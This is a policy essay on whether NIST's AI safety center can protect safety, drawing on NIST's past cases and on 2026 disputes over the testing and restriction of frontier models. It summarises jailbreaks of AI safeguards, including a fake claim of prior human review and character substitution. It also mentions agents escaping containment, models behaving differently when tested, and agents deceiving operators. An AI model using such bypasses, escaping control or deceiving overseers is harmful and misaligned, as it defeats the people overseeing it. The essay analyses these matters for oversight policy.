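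This continuity weakens the case for worrying about mission statements by themselves. The center's staff kept doing much of the same technical work after Lutnick removed safety from their mission, which suggests that a competitiveness clause in a new statute would not necessarily stop them either. But that work also depended on particular people staying in their jobs and on superiors who let them continue. Since June 2026, outsiders have had to rely mostly on anonymous accounts for evidence that the center still tests American models, and they have even less information about what it finds.

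## How NIST has carried out earlier safety and security duties

The center is only three years old, so its history is weak evidence of how NIST's purposes affect safety work over the long run. NIST and its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, have a much longer record. In 1953 the Secretary of Commerce forced out the Bureau's director after the Bureau's tests hurt a small manufacturer. In 2002 Congress passed a special law under which NIST investigates building collapses. In 2006 NIST published a security standard containing a weakness that the National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly put there. If NIST's industrial purposes distort its protective work, these cases might show signs of it.

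### The battery additive affair

Battery AD-X2 was a powder that Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, began selling in the late 1940s to revive worn-out car batteries. It consisted almost entirely of Epsom salt (magnesium sulfate) and Glauber's salt (sodium sulfate). According to *Political currents* (Martin, 2025), the Bureau began testing such "battery dopes" in the early 1920s and first condemned them in 1925. Ritchie insisted that his product was different, and Merle Randall, a retired Berkeley chemistry professor whom he employed as a consultant, supported him.

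Testing products for regulators was a tiny part of the Bureau's work. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's official history, puts the cost at $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05 percent of the budget. Most of these tests were for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which dealt with misleading advertising, and the Post Office, which dealt with mail fraud. The Bureau had no power to stop a sale. Its policy was to publish findings about classes of products and to avoid naming brands without the manufacturer's consent.

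In August 1950 the Bureau departed from this policy and let the National Better Business Bureau report, by name, that AD-X2 did not work. The following January the Bureau of Standards published its own circular on battery additives, without brand names. Ritchie's sales fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of 1951 to $40,000 in the last. He encouraged his distributors to complain to Congress, and 28 senators wrote to the Bureau of Standards in the second half of 1951.

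The Bureau kept testing AD-X2, trying it on 126 batteries between March 1952 and May 1953, and found no benefit. But in December 1952 the Senate's small business committee released results from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that seemed to contradict the Bureau. The university's scientists had found that the powder had some effects in very dilute acid, but had drawn no conclusion about its commercial value. The committee's press release left out one scientist's comment that he could not connect these effects with any benefit in normal use.

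On February 24, 1953, a month after President Eisenhower took office, the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders marked "Fraudulent." The Postmaster General suspended the fraud order three days later at the request of Eisenhower's Secretary of Commerce, Sinclair Weeks. Weeks was a former president of the National Association of Manufacturers and had been a director of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it.

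Craig Sheaffer, the assistant secretary who supervised the Bureau, then ordered it to stop giving the public information about battery additives. On March 24 he told the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, that Weeks wanted him to resign. A week later Weeks told senators that he was "not a man of science" but thought the Bureau had not been objective enough, because its scientists "discount entirely the play of the market place".

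Newspapers and scientific societies attacked the dismissal. As many as 400 Bureau employees threatened to resign. The problem was worst in the divisions that developed weapons, whose head warned that any disturbance would set back the country's guided missile program.

Weeks had promised the Senate a review of the Bureau, and he needed eminent scientists for it. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, refused to organize a study of the battery tests unless Astin stayed on for the time being. Weeks gave in on April 17, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect. When he later asked the Bureau's Visiting Committee for candidates to replace Astin, it unanimously recommended keeping him, and Weeks reinstated him in August. In October the Academy's reviewers called the Bureau's battery testing excellent and agreed that the evidence showed AD-X2 had no merit.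 Astin ran the Bureau until 1969.

### What protected Astin

Astin had very little legal protection. He was a civil servant, but the civil service rules did not cover his position, and he served at the pleasure of the president. No earlier administration had asked a director of the Bureau to resign, because officials regarded the job as professional, not political. This was only a custom, and it did not stop Weeks from asking Astin to resign. Nothing stopped the Trump administration from removing the center's director in April 2026 either.

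The main legal protection was the Visiting Committee, which the founding law had created to review the Bureau's work every year and report to the Secretary. The committee could not block a dismissal, but it gave respected outsiders an official position from which to object. Martin found that some members had doubts about Astin at first and considered using the dispute to replace him with someone they preferred. Four of the five members in 1953 came from universities. The law now requires a majority from American industry, and such a committee might be slower to defend a director whose findings had hurt a company.

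The professional protections were stronger. The staff could credibly threaten to leave because private companies were offering them high salaries, and the government could not easily replace people who designed missiles. Weeks also needed the Academy's support, because a review without it would have persuaded few scientists.

These protections saved Astin's job but did much less for his findings. In April 1953 the Commerce Department stopped distribution of the circular on battery additives, and the staff stored the copies in an attic. As far as NIST could determine, the department never lifted the ban. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order altogether in August. The FTC brought a case against Ritchie in 1954, heard testimony from satisfied customers in 13 cities, and dismissed it in 1956. Another review committee recommended that the Secretary share responsibility for policy on commercial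 product tests, and the Bureau eventually stopped doing them.

Martin describes the outcome as "a political and institutional victory" for the scientists, but it left motorists with less protection from useless additives than they had before Weeks arrived. The center assesses named models, which is close to the product testing the Bureau gave up, so the end of that testing is at least as relevant to the center as the fact that Astin kept his job.

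The affair also weakens the idea that NIST's statutory purposes are the main danger. Weeks overruled the Bureau decades before Congress added the competitiveness purpose in 1988, and he was not the first Secretary to overrule it about a product. Around the start of 1946, the Bureau began sending inquirers a letter from its director stating that Aquella, a waterproofing paint, was no more effective than other coatings. More than 20,000 people asked for the letter. The governor of Georgia complained on behalf of people who hoped to sell the paint, and Secretary Henry Wallace, a Democrat, retracted the letter. The Bureau sent out a summary of its test results instead. Both Secretaries were responding to businesses with political support, and they could have done so just as easily if the Bureau's law had contained a perfect safety clause.

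In June 1953 the physicist Gaylord Harnwell suggested in *Physics Today* that the Bureau should become an independent agency if its place in the Commerce Department exposed it to harmful commercial pressure. Congress passed no legislation in response to the affair, so the next director had no more legal protection than Astin had.

### A safety law for building failures

About half a century later, Congress did write detailed protections into a law for one kind of NIST work. After the World Trade Center collapsed on September 11, 2001, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sent a team of mostly volunteer engineers to find out why. According to the House Committee on Science's *The Investigation of the World Trade Center Collapse* (2006), critics complained that the team arrived almost a month after the attack, had limited access to building records, and lost evidence when others disposed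 of the steel too early. In May 2002, a witness told the House that NIST's upcoming investigation would face similar obstacles unless the agency could subpoena information.

In October 2002, the president signed the *National Construction Safety Team Act*, which was based partly on the law governing the National Transportation Safety Board. Under the act, NIST's director may send a team of experts, within 48 hours if practicable, after a building failure that killed many people or could have. The purpose of an investigation is to make American buildings safer and structurally sounder, and the act does not mention competitiveness.

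Each team must establish the likely technical cause of the failure, evaluate the evacuation and emergency response, and recommend any specific changes needed in building standards and codes. Its members may enter the site, inspect records, and test or remove evidence. The director can subpoena witnesses and documents, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. These powers are a significant exception for NIST, but they have not made it a regulator.

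Congress also required the director or a representative to hold regular public briefings, and the team to issue a public report within 90 days of completing its investigation. Every year the director must tell the House and Senate committees that oversee NIST how far others have carried out the teams' recommendations. An advisory committee that the director sets up must send the same committees its own evaluation.

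Under the law, NIST cannot find individuals or companies at fault or require anyone to adopt a building standard, and nobody may use its reports in a lawsuit for damages. The director can keep information secret if releasing it might endanger the public. Congress provided no additional money and let the director decide whether to send a team. The 90-day limit starts only when an investigation ends, so it doesn't restrict how long the investigation takes.

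In 2022 Congress strengthened the law by giving the teams' investigations priority over civil suits. Lawmakers do not seem to have thought that the exemption from lawsuits or the lack of power to punish made the arrangement useless.

### From the World Trade Center to the building codes

NIST had announced its World Trade Center investigation in August 2002 and continued it under the new law. About 200 people took part, and FEMA paid the $16 million cost. The investigators interviewed nearly 1,200 survivors and emergency workers, analyzed 236 pieces of steel, and used computer models to simulate the aircraft impacts and the fires. They concluded that the towers would have remained standing if the impacts had not knocked fireproofing off the steel. They also estimated that about 14,000 people might have died if the buildings had been full.

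Some findings were unwelcome to powerful organizations. In April 2005 the investigators said publicly that neither tower had enough staircases to meet any major American building code. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which had built the towers, disputed this.

NIST completed its report on the two World Trade Center towers in October 2005. Its 30 recommendations affected 37 national codes, standards, guidelines and regulations. Sally Regenhard, whose firefighter son died in the attack, told the House Committee on Science that the recommendations were too vague. She also criticized NIST for being reluctant to use its subpoena power or lay blame. James Quintiere, a fire engineer who had worked at NIST for 19 years, wrote that NIST had not fully used its authority and that government lawyers had deterred fact-finding. He also complained that NIST was taking too long to investigate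 a third building, 7 World Trade Center.

Congress had not authorized NIST to find fault, so the complaint about blame was about the law rather than the agency's conduct. The complaint about subpoenas is more troubling because Congress had given NIST the power to issue them. Regenhard thought the problem was that NIST was by nature a research agency, not an investigative one, and the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, agreed with that description. An agency that relies on voluntary cooperation for most of its work may hesitate to compel it even when it has the power to do so.

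NIST was more forceful in following up its recommendations. It assigned a staff member to each one and hired the National Institute of Building Sciences to turn the suitable ones into draft code language. State and local governments set building codes, usually by adopting model codes from the International Code Council, whose members include local officials, building owners and construction companies. An official of the Portland Cement Association, a trade group, told ENR that professional bodies had already rejected many of NIST's proposals and that he did not expect the report to change much.

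The Council adopted a first group of changes for the 2007 supplement to its building code. It approved 23 more in September 2008 and another 17 in May 2010, some of which may have come from NIST's work on 7 World Trade Center. The two later rounds alone produced 40 changes, so the cement official was wrong about the model codes.

These figures count code changes, and one recommendation could lead to several, so they do not show how many of the 30 recommendations reached the codes. NIST did not expect every recommendation to affect model building codes, because some concerned research, training or more specialized standards, so NIST (2011) also tracked the status of each one separately. States and cities could also reject parts of the model codes, although NIST says they generally adopt most provisions. Even so, this is a substantial result for an agency that could not order changes to buildings.

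The construction law is the best existing model for a specific safety statute that NIST carries out. By 2002 the competitiveness purpose had been in the NIST Act for 14 years, but investigators still recommended changes that were likely to cost builders money. The law gave them their own purpose, a list of questions to answer and a duty to publish the answers, so the agency's general purposes could have little effect on the result.

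The conditions were also unusually favorable. Thousands of people had died, and their families were pressing Congress and NIST for answers. Nobody could easily argue that stricter building codes would lose the market to a rival, because American office towers do not compete with Chinese ones. A finding that an unreleased AI model is dangerous might concern a harm that has not happened yet, and the developer could argue that stricter rules would lose the market to a rival.

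### A compromised security standard

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 made NIST responsible for security standards and guidelines for federal information systems, except national security systems. American companies and other countries have widely adopted these standards and guidelines. According to NIST, Congress also directed it to consult other agencies, including the NSA, to coordinate their work and avoid conflicting standards. The NSA is expert in cryptography, but its job includes reading other people's communications, so it may not always want encryption to be strong.

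In 2006 NIST issued a standard that included a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption depends on random numbers, because someone who can predict them can often work out the keys. The generator used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together or multiplied by whole numbers. At each step it multiplied Q by a secret number, r, to produce its output, and multiplied P by the same r to produce its next secret state.

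This design is unsafe if someone knows a number e such that P = eQ. That person can reconstruct the point rQ from a small amount of output and multiply it by e to get e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP, which gives the generator's next state and lets them predict its later output. Calculating e from P and Q is practically impossible, but whoever chose the points could have chosen e first and derived one point from the other. Ordinary tests of randomness would not reveal that they had done so.

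NIST included the generator even though cryptographers had raised concerns about it. In September 2013, news organizations reported that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to insert a backdoor in the generator, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* reports that outside experts later said NIST included the generator because the agency lacked expertise in some areas of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much.

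NIST then acted fairly quickly. That fall it advised the public to stop using the generator and reopened the standard for comment, according to a timeline by Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer. In early 2014 it published a draft description of how it develops cryptographic standards, and its director asked the Visiting Committee to have outside experts examine the process.

The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology published its conclusions that July in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). According to NIST's summary (2014), the committee recommended that the agency involve outside cryptographers more, try to hire more technical staff and clarify its relationship with the NSA. Under the report, NIST could seek the NSA's advice but had to be able to "assess it and reject it when warranted" (quoted in Help Net Security, *NIST releases report on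 cryptography expertise*). NIST (2015) responded publicly the following February and removed the generator from the revised standard a few months later.

This pressure did not come from industry. Companies that build NIST's standards into their products need customers to trust those standards, and a suspected American backdoor hurts sales abroad. If the competitiveness purpose had any influence here, it should have favored security. A committee with an industrial majority also organized the outside review, which is a good reason not to assume such a committee will always be lenient with NIST.

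The pressure came from a security agency that Congress had told NIST to consult. This matters for the center because President Trump's June 2026 order gave the NSA a leading role in testing models' cyber capabilities, and H.R. 9363 would require the center to consult intelligence agencies. A duty to consult is sensible because those agencies know things that NIST does not, but a small staff cannot easily tell when an adviser is mistaken or has an interest of its own. The bill's limit on specially hired technical experts could therefore matter more for safety than anything in its statement of aims.

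### Why some duties held up better than others

Congress gave NIST clear mandates for both building investigations and computer security. A specific mandate helped the building investigators, but it was not enough in computer security. Officials can complete a required standard on time and still produce a bad one. The construction law went further by specifying what investigators had to explain and requiring regular reports on what happened to their recommendations.

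Publication duties made a bigger difference. Sheaffer could suppress a scientific circular in 1953 because the Bureau was allowed but not required to publish it. NIST has a legal deadline for reporting on a building failure. If a Secretary suppressed such a report, NIST would miss the deadline, and two congressional committees would have reason to ask why. H.R. 9363 would allow but not require the center's director to publish evaluations, which would leave the center in much the same position as the Bureau in 1953.

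The random number generator shows that publishing a standard may not be enough to get its flaws fixed. Outsiders had seen the problem, but NIST withdrew its support only after the Snowden documents came out, seven years after it published the standard. If NIST had been required to answer serious technical objections in public before issuing a standard, the public might have learned how heavily it was relying on the NSA. The center could follow the same rule for its testing methods without revealing a company's secrets.

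Outside reviewers vindicated the Bureau in 1953 and criticized NIST in 2014. In both cases, an official asked for the review after a crisis but was not required to. The advisory committee on building failures is better placed because it already exists when a building falls, and it reports to Congress every year.

Professional culture was the strongest protection against pressure in 1953, but it was a weak one by 2006. The Bureau's scientists knew what to do when a businessman with no scientific training rejected controlled experiments in favor of testimonials. Loyalty to evidence was less help to NIST's small group of cryptographers. They probably found it harder to distrust their colleagues at the NSA, who were experts in the same field, served the same government and seemed to have more evidence.

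None of these cases shows NIST's industrial purposes changing a safety or security finding. The evidence suggests that the influence came from political superiors in 1953 and from a security agency in 2006. But famous cases are a biased sample, because a project that managers never proposed can't cause a scandal. Also, neither of the two cases since 1988 involved a NIST finding that would seriously damage a leading American exporter, which would be the hardest test of whether the competitiveness purpose affects findings.

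### Batteries, buildings and AI models

Some AI testing closely resembles the work on AD-X2. To measure uplift, for example, researchers can give one group of novices access to a model, leave another group without it and compare how well they do. The Bureau similarly treated some cells of a battery with AD-X2 and left the others untreated. In both cases, the comparison provides better evidence than a testimonial.

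The AD-X2 hearings also suggest that such results may be hard to defend. Senators could not believe that so many experienced businessmen were wrong about a product they kept buying. Astin replied that a laboratory test was more practical because its conditions were easier to control. Martin thinks the Bureau's statistical reasoning was too opaque to persuade lawmakers. A developer with millions of satisfied users could make the same argument about an AI model that Ritchie made about AD-X2, and the center's statistics would be no easier to explain than the Bureau's were.

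A later experiment with AD-X2 shows that the senators' doubts about short tests had some merit, although the result went against Ritchie. In July 1953 the Bureau treated three of the six cells in its own power supply and put all six back into service. After ten and a half years, the treated cells averaged only 3.5 percent of the capacity of the untreated ones. Six cells is a tiny sample, but the Bureau's earlier tests had found only negligible harm. Developers release new AI models far too often for anyone to run a test this long on them, so slow effects will be easy to miss.

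AI models are also much less stable than a packet of salts. A model's behavior can change with its instructions, the tools it can use or an update from its developer, and a capable model may behave differently when it detects a test. A negative result is also harder to interpret, because testers who find no dangerous capability in a model may have failed to draw it out. That mistake could do enormous harm, whereas the Bureau's finding that AD-X2 had no benefit would, if wrong, have wasted only a few batteries.

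Building investigations differ from the center's work mainly in their timing. NIST's engineers worked backward from the towers' collapse to its cause, whereas people who test an AI model before release have to predict failures that nobody has seen. The engineers could also send their recommendations to code-writing bodies whose rules local governments were already enforcing. AI has no equally established way to turn a technical finding into a binding rule. The construction law is therefore a better template for investigating AI incidents than for testing new models, although its publication duties would suit both.

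NIST's cryptography work is the closest match for work on jailbreaks and hidden backdoors in AI models. In both, testers must anticipate an intelligent opponent, and a product can work perfectly until someone attacks it. But outsiders could study Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published its formula. They cannot study an unreleased model this way, and often cannot study a released one, because many developers keep their models' parameters secret. Only the developer and a few testers with special access can check the center's results for these models.

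## What a body without power to compel can do for safety

NIST is non-regulatory because Congress has given it almost no power over private companies. Whether it favors them is a separate question. The National Transportation Safety Board cannot make airlines or regulators follow its recommendations, but it is not generally seen as putting the airlines first. The Bureau of Industry and Security is part of the Commerce Department, like NIST, and shares the department's growth mission, yet in June 2026 it used export controls that drove a leading American company's best models off the market.

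The center's lack of power to compel limits what its staff can achieve, even if they care only about safety, but it doesn't show whose interests the center serves.

### What developers hand over

The clearest benefit of voluntary testing is access to systems that outsiders would not otherwise see. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave the center and the British AI Security Institute several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. Government testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment, and Anthropic's engineers used the results to strengthen the system. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* mentions two of the methods that got past the safeguards: claiming that a human had already carried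 out a review, and substituting characters in the text. Anthropic later patched both weaknesses.

This account comes from Anthropic, which benefits from looking cooperative. But Anthropic also admits that government staff broke its defenses, which is a little embarrassing and makes the account more believable. A legal order probably would not have produced the same result. Anthropic showed the testers unfinished work, and a company that expects a penalty has good reason to show only the finished product.

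Developers can also lend people and computers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to put technical staff alongside government evaluators and to provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. According to Axios, OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions while the center tested GPT-5.6. This help matters a great deal to such a small office, but it also makes the center more dependent on the companies it is testing.

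But a developer could give the center excellent access to a model without revealing how it uses its models internally, protects its information or makes decisions about safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors look at these things too. It finds that even the best outside assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information.

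### How other bodies make NIST documents binding

NIST cannot force anyone to follow its documents, but other bodies can make them legally binding, for example by writing them into contracts. Defense Department contracts require companies that handle certain sensitive information to follow a NIST publication on protecting it, and a contractor that lies about its compliance can face a fraud claim.

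States can instead give companies an incentive to follow NIST's guidance. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business has a defense against some lawsuits over data breaches if its security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish an account of how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. A NIST standard for testing dangerous capabilities would be an obvious choice, and a developer that ignored it would face questions about why.

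Federal agencies also use NIST's work in their own rules. Hospitals generally have to notify patients when someone gains improper access to their records, unless the records were properly encrypted, and the Department of Health and Human Services cites NIST publications to define proper encryption. RAND has examined how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors to draw lessons for frontier AI developers and the government.

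In all these cases NIST does the technical work and someone else decides whether to require it. This has probably done more for security than NIST could have by relying on people to follow its advice voluntarily, but it is slow. Code writers were still adding lessons from the World Trade Center to the model building codes almost five years after NIST's main report, and a frontier AI model can be out of date in months. Advice must also be precise to make good law, because nobody can break a rule that only tells them to "consider" something.

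Companies also have much more reason to lobby NIST about a document's wording once other bodies start to enforce it. If NIST favored industry, it could weaken those bodies' rules, even though it had no power to make them itself.

### What dependence on goodwill costs

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that voluntary review cannot last because developers "can walk away at any time". That has not happened so far, and more companies have signed testing agreements. But a developer could also make testing less useful without walking away, by providing a model only a few days before launch or withholding the version that its own staff use. Anthropic's offer of expanded early access applies to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and the company will presumably be the first to judge which of its models do.

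The center also depends on companies to tell it when something goes wrong. After AI agents escaped containment in a series of incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI said that companies' voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". In remarks published by the institute, Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting and the ability to investigate serious cases.

It is harder to tell whether dependence on goodwill softens the center's findings, because a tester who omits an awkward paragraph leaves no evidence of the omission. The 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that the office could publish unflattering results about a company that had just given it access. There is no comparable report from 2026. Instead, Anthropic announced that the center's researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

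That judgment may well be correct, but the public knows of it only through the company whose product the center was judging. When the government does not publish its assessments of American models, developers can quote the favorable parts and leave out the rest. The administration, not Anthropic, stopped the center's reports, so their absence is not evidence that the center was lenient, but without them nobody outside can check its assessments.

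### The model restrictions of June 2026

June 2026 tested what technical advice is worth when it comes from people without authority. Early that month, President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. The administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*. Trump had postponed an earlier version of the order because he did not want to "get in the way of" the country's lead over China.

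On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with the more restricted Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had worked with the US government, the British institute, private organizations and its own teams to attack those safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Transformer reported that the center seems to have tested the model just before it went offline.

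Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. On June 12 the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Lutnick then sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national, including those living in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

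Officials have given different explanations for the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether the bureau had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the center, S&P Global (2026) reports. But a senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

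Transformer's conclusion that the center's evaluations had little influence seems the most likely, though Kessler's testimony raises some doubt. Kessler did not say that the center had recommended restricting the model, and if its researchers thought the safeguards extraordinarily strong, they probably didn't recommend that. But officials may have relied on the center's tests of what the underlying model could do. As the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out, Anthropic itself thought Mythos 5 too dangerous to release publicly, so an easy way around Fable 5's safeguards would have been a serious matter.

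Much of the dispute was about measurement. Administration officials said the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every other model the company tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. A government laboratory could have repeated those tests and published the results.

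It could also have provided a scale for how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic notes that the industry has no agreed scale, so governments have no agreed standard for when to act. The company is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under their proposal, severity depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. NIST has long written scales like this, and doing so requires no power to compel. If it had published one by June, officials would have had to explain why a low-scoring jailbreak justified pulling a product, or Anthropic would have had to explain a high score. Leaving the job to developers is risky because they have an interest in where "severe" begins.

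The center had a more definite role in ending the restrictions. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and the center tested it. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Even so, according to Transformer, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The center could help show that a fix worked, but others decided that Anthropic had to make one and when it was good enough.

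Before the Anthropic dispute was over, two White House offices, those of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser, asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government had never before asked an American developer to limit a model before its release. OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of partners and shared their names with the government, but said that this should not become "the long-term default". The company released the model widely in July, after the center had tested it further. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light", but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted".

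Whichever description is right, OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the government's program is now voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same view in June. Kessler did little to dispel that view, telling the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in Trump's order.

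The center's access therefore no longer depends on goodwill alone. The threat of export controls will probably lead companies to submit more models for testing, which is good for safety. It may also make them less candid, since a developer that expects to lose a product within hours of reporting a flaw will hesitate to report one. H.R. 9363's limit on using a developer's information to regulate it would not have prevented this episode, because the information came from Amazon.

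The threat also rests on doubtful law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers that Congress never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts". In June, no procedure made the officials with authority use the technical facts, and the office that had those facts had no authority itself.

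### The British institute

On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, Xander Davies, the head of the British institute's red team, announced on X that the team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behavior. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the team needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it could sometimes make the model carry out several steps of a malicious task.

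The American center made no comparable public statement. Legal power cannot explain this difference in openness, because the British institute also lacks direct regulatory powers, and most of the developers it tests are foreign companies that could refuse to deal with it. The British institute's much larger budget and staff, and its government's permission to talk about the work, are a more likely explanation. The institute also has close ties to the security services. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025.

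The comparison is imperfect. In recent safety documents, developers credit the British institute with several discoveries and the center with none, but the center did find weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier classifiers, and some of its later findings may have stayed private. Britain also has less to lose when a test embarrasses an American company. Its institute might be more cautious if most frontier developers were British.

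The institute's skill also did not give it control over events. Anthropic released Fable 5 while Davies's team was still making progress against it. The government laboratory's public warning had less effect in Washington than one executive's conversation with the Treasury Secretary. Amazon's report appears to have prompted the export controls, although some people at first suspected that the British jailbreak had.

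The British example suggests that Congress could make the center much better at finding and explaining dangers without giving it new legal powers, mainly by providing money, staff and freedom to publish. Legal powers matter when a developer refuses to provide a model or fix a serious problem, and the British institute can't compel a developer to do either. No major developer has yet shut the institute out, so how it would respond is unknown.

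### Standards that developers must meet

On October 7, 2026, Senator Cantwell proposed a way to connect technical findings to legal consequences. Earlier that year she had cosponsored S. 3952, under which the center would write voluntary guidance. But in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, she calls on NIST to write "clear, transparent, measurable, risk-based standards" for any AI that might lead to a catastrophe. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards.

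The plan explicitly includes dangers missing from the center's task list. NIST's standards would have to address loss of human control, automated improvement of AI systems, and agents that escape secure testing environments, as well as cyberattacks and weapons. Systems with dangerous capabilities would get closer review, and NIST would write specialized standards for open-source models.

Government and outside testers would share the ongoing work of checking models. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that tests for nuclear or biological weapons might need national security expertise, while third parties might be suited to testing whether agents deceive their operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Developers would also have to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in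 which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

Cantwell has not yet published legislative text, and the plan does not specify who would enforce it. The aide said the enforcer would emerge in negotiations and that penalties could be civil or criminal. The White House took a different approach a week earlier, announcing voluntary commitments by six companies to independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes these as a continuation of self-regulation. There is more agreement about the center's capacity. On October 13, Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked the administration to give the center enough money and expertise to keep up with frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated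 Approach*.

Whether NIST could remain non-regulatory under Cantwell's plan depends on how Congress wrote the law. NIST's oldest field offers a good precedent. NIST publishes a handbook, written with help from state and local officials, that sets technical requirements for devices such as shop scales and fuel pumps. States adopt the requirements into law, and their inspectors can take a faulty pump out of service, so NIST can provide expertise without regulating the gas station.

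Congress could copy this arrangement by having another agency decide which NIST standards to make mandatory. That agency would be the regulator, but it could delay or weaken a standard. Congress could instead require developers to meet whatever standards NIST issued. NIST would then be making binding rules, even if the Justice Department collected the fines, and it would be hard to keep calling it non-regulatory. It would probably have to follow the formal procedures for federal rules and defend its standards in court.

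Other proposals also separate these jobs. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would have the government set binding standards and send examiners to check compliance. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would license private auditors, while the U.S. Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

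Dividing the work this way would preserve NIST's formal status better than it would preserve developers' trust. Anthropic might be less willing to show the center an early, flawed defense if NIST could use what it learned to write next year's mandatory standard. Congress could reduce this problem by leaving compliance tests to auditors and letting the center do research under separate agreements. But the people writing a standard need to know how models fail for it to be useful, so some of that information would still have to reach them. Because voluntary findings had so little influence in June, standards that developers cannot ignore seem worth losing some candor.

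Binding standards would also give NIST's 1988 purposes more legal weight. A developer now has little reason to sue NIST over advice it can ignore. If NIST's standards could stop a release, a developer might sue and argue that the agency had failed to consider the competitiveness of American industry, as those purposes suggest it should. Congress could address this with one sentence stating that the standards exist to prevent catastrophic harm and that this aim prevails over the general purposes of the NIST Act.

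## Whether a home outside NIST would protect safety better

Congress could give the center's work to a body with no competitiveness purpose instead of ranking safety above competitiveness in NIST's law. Scholars have studied this choice for other agencies, and the United States has tried several times to end a dual mandate, which legally requires one agency both to promote an industry and to protect the public from it.

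### Why agencies neglect some of their duties

In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the law professor Eric Biber draws on an economic model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. In the model, a worker has two tasks, and effort spent on one leaves less for the other. If the employer can measure only the first task and rewards it strongly, the worker will neglect the second. Biber expects that agencies will likewise tend to neglect a secondary goal when it is hard to measure and conflicts with the main one. The U.S. Forest Service is a standard example, since the timber it sells is easier to measure than the health of a forest.

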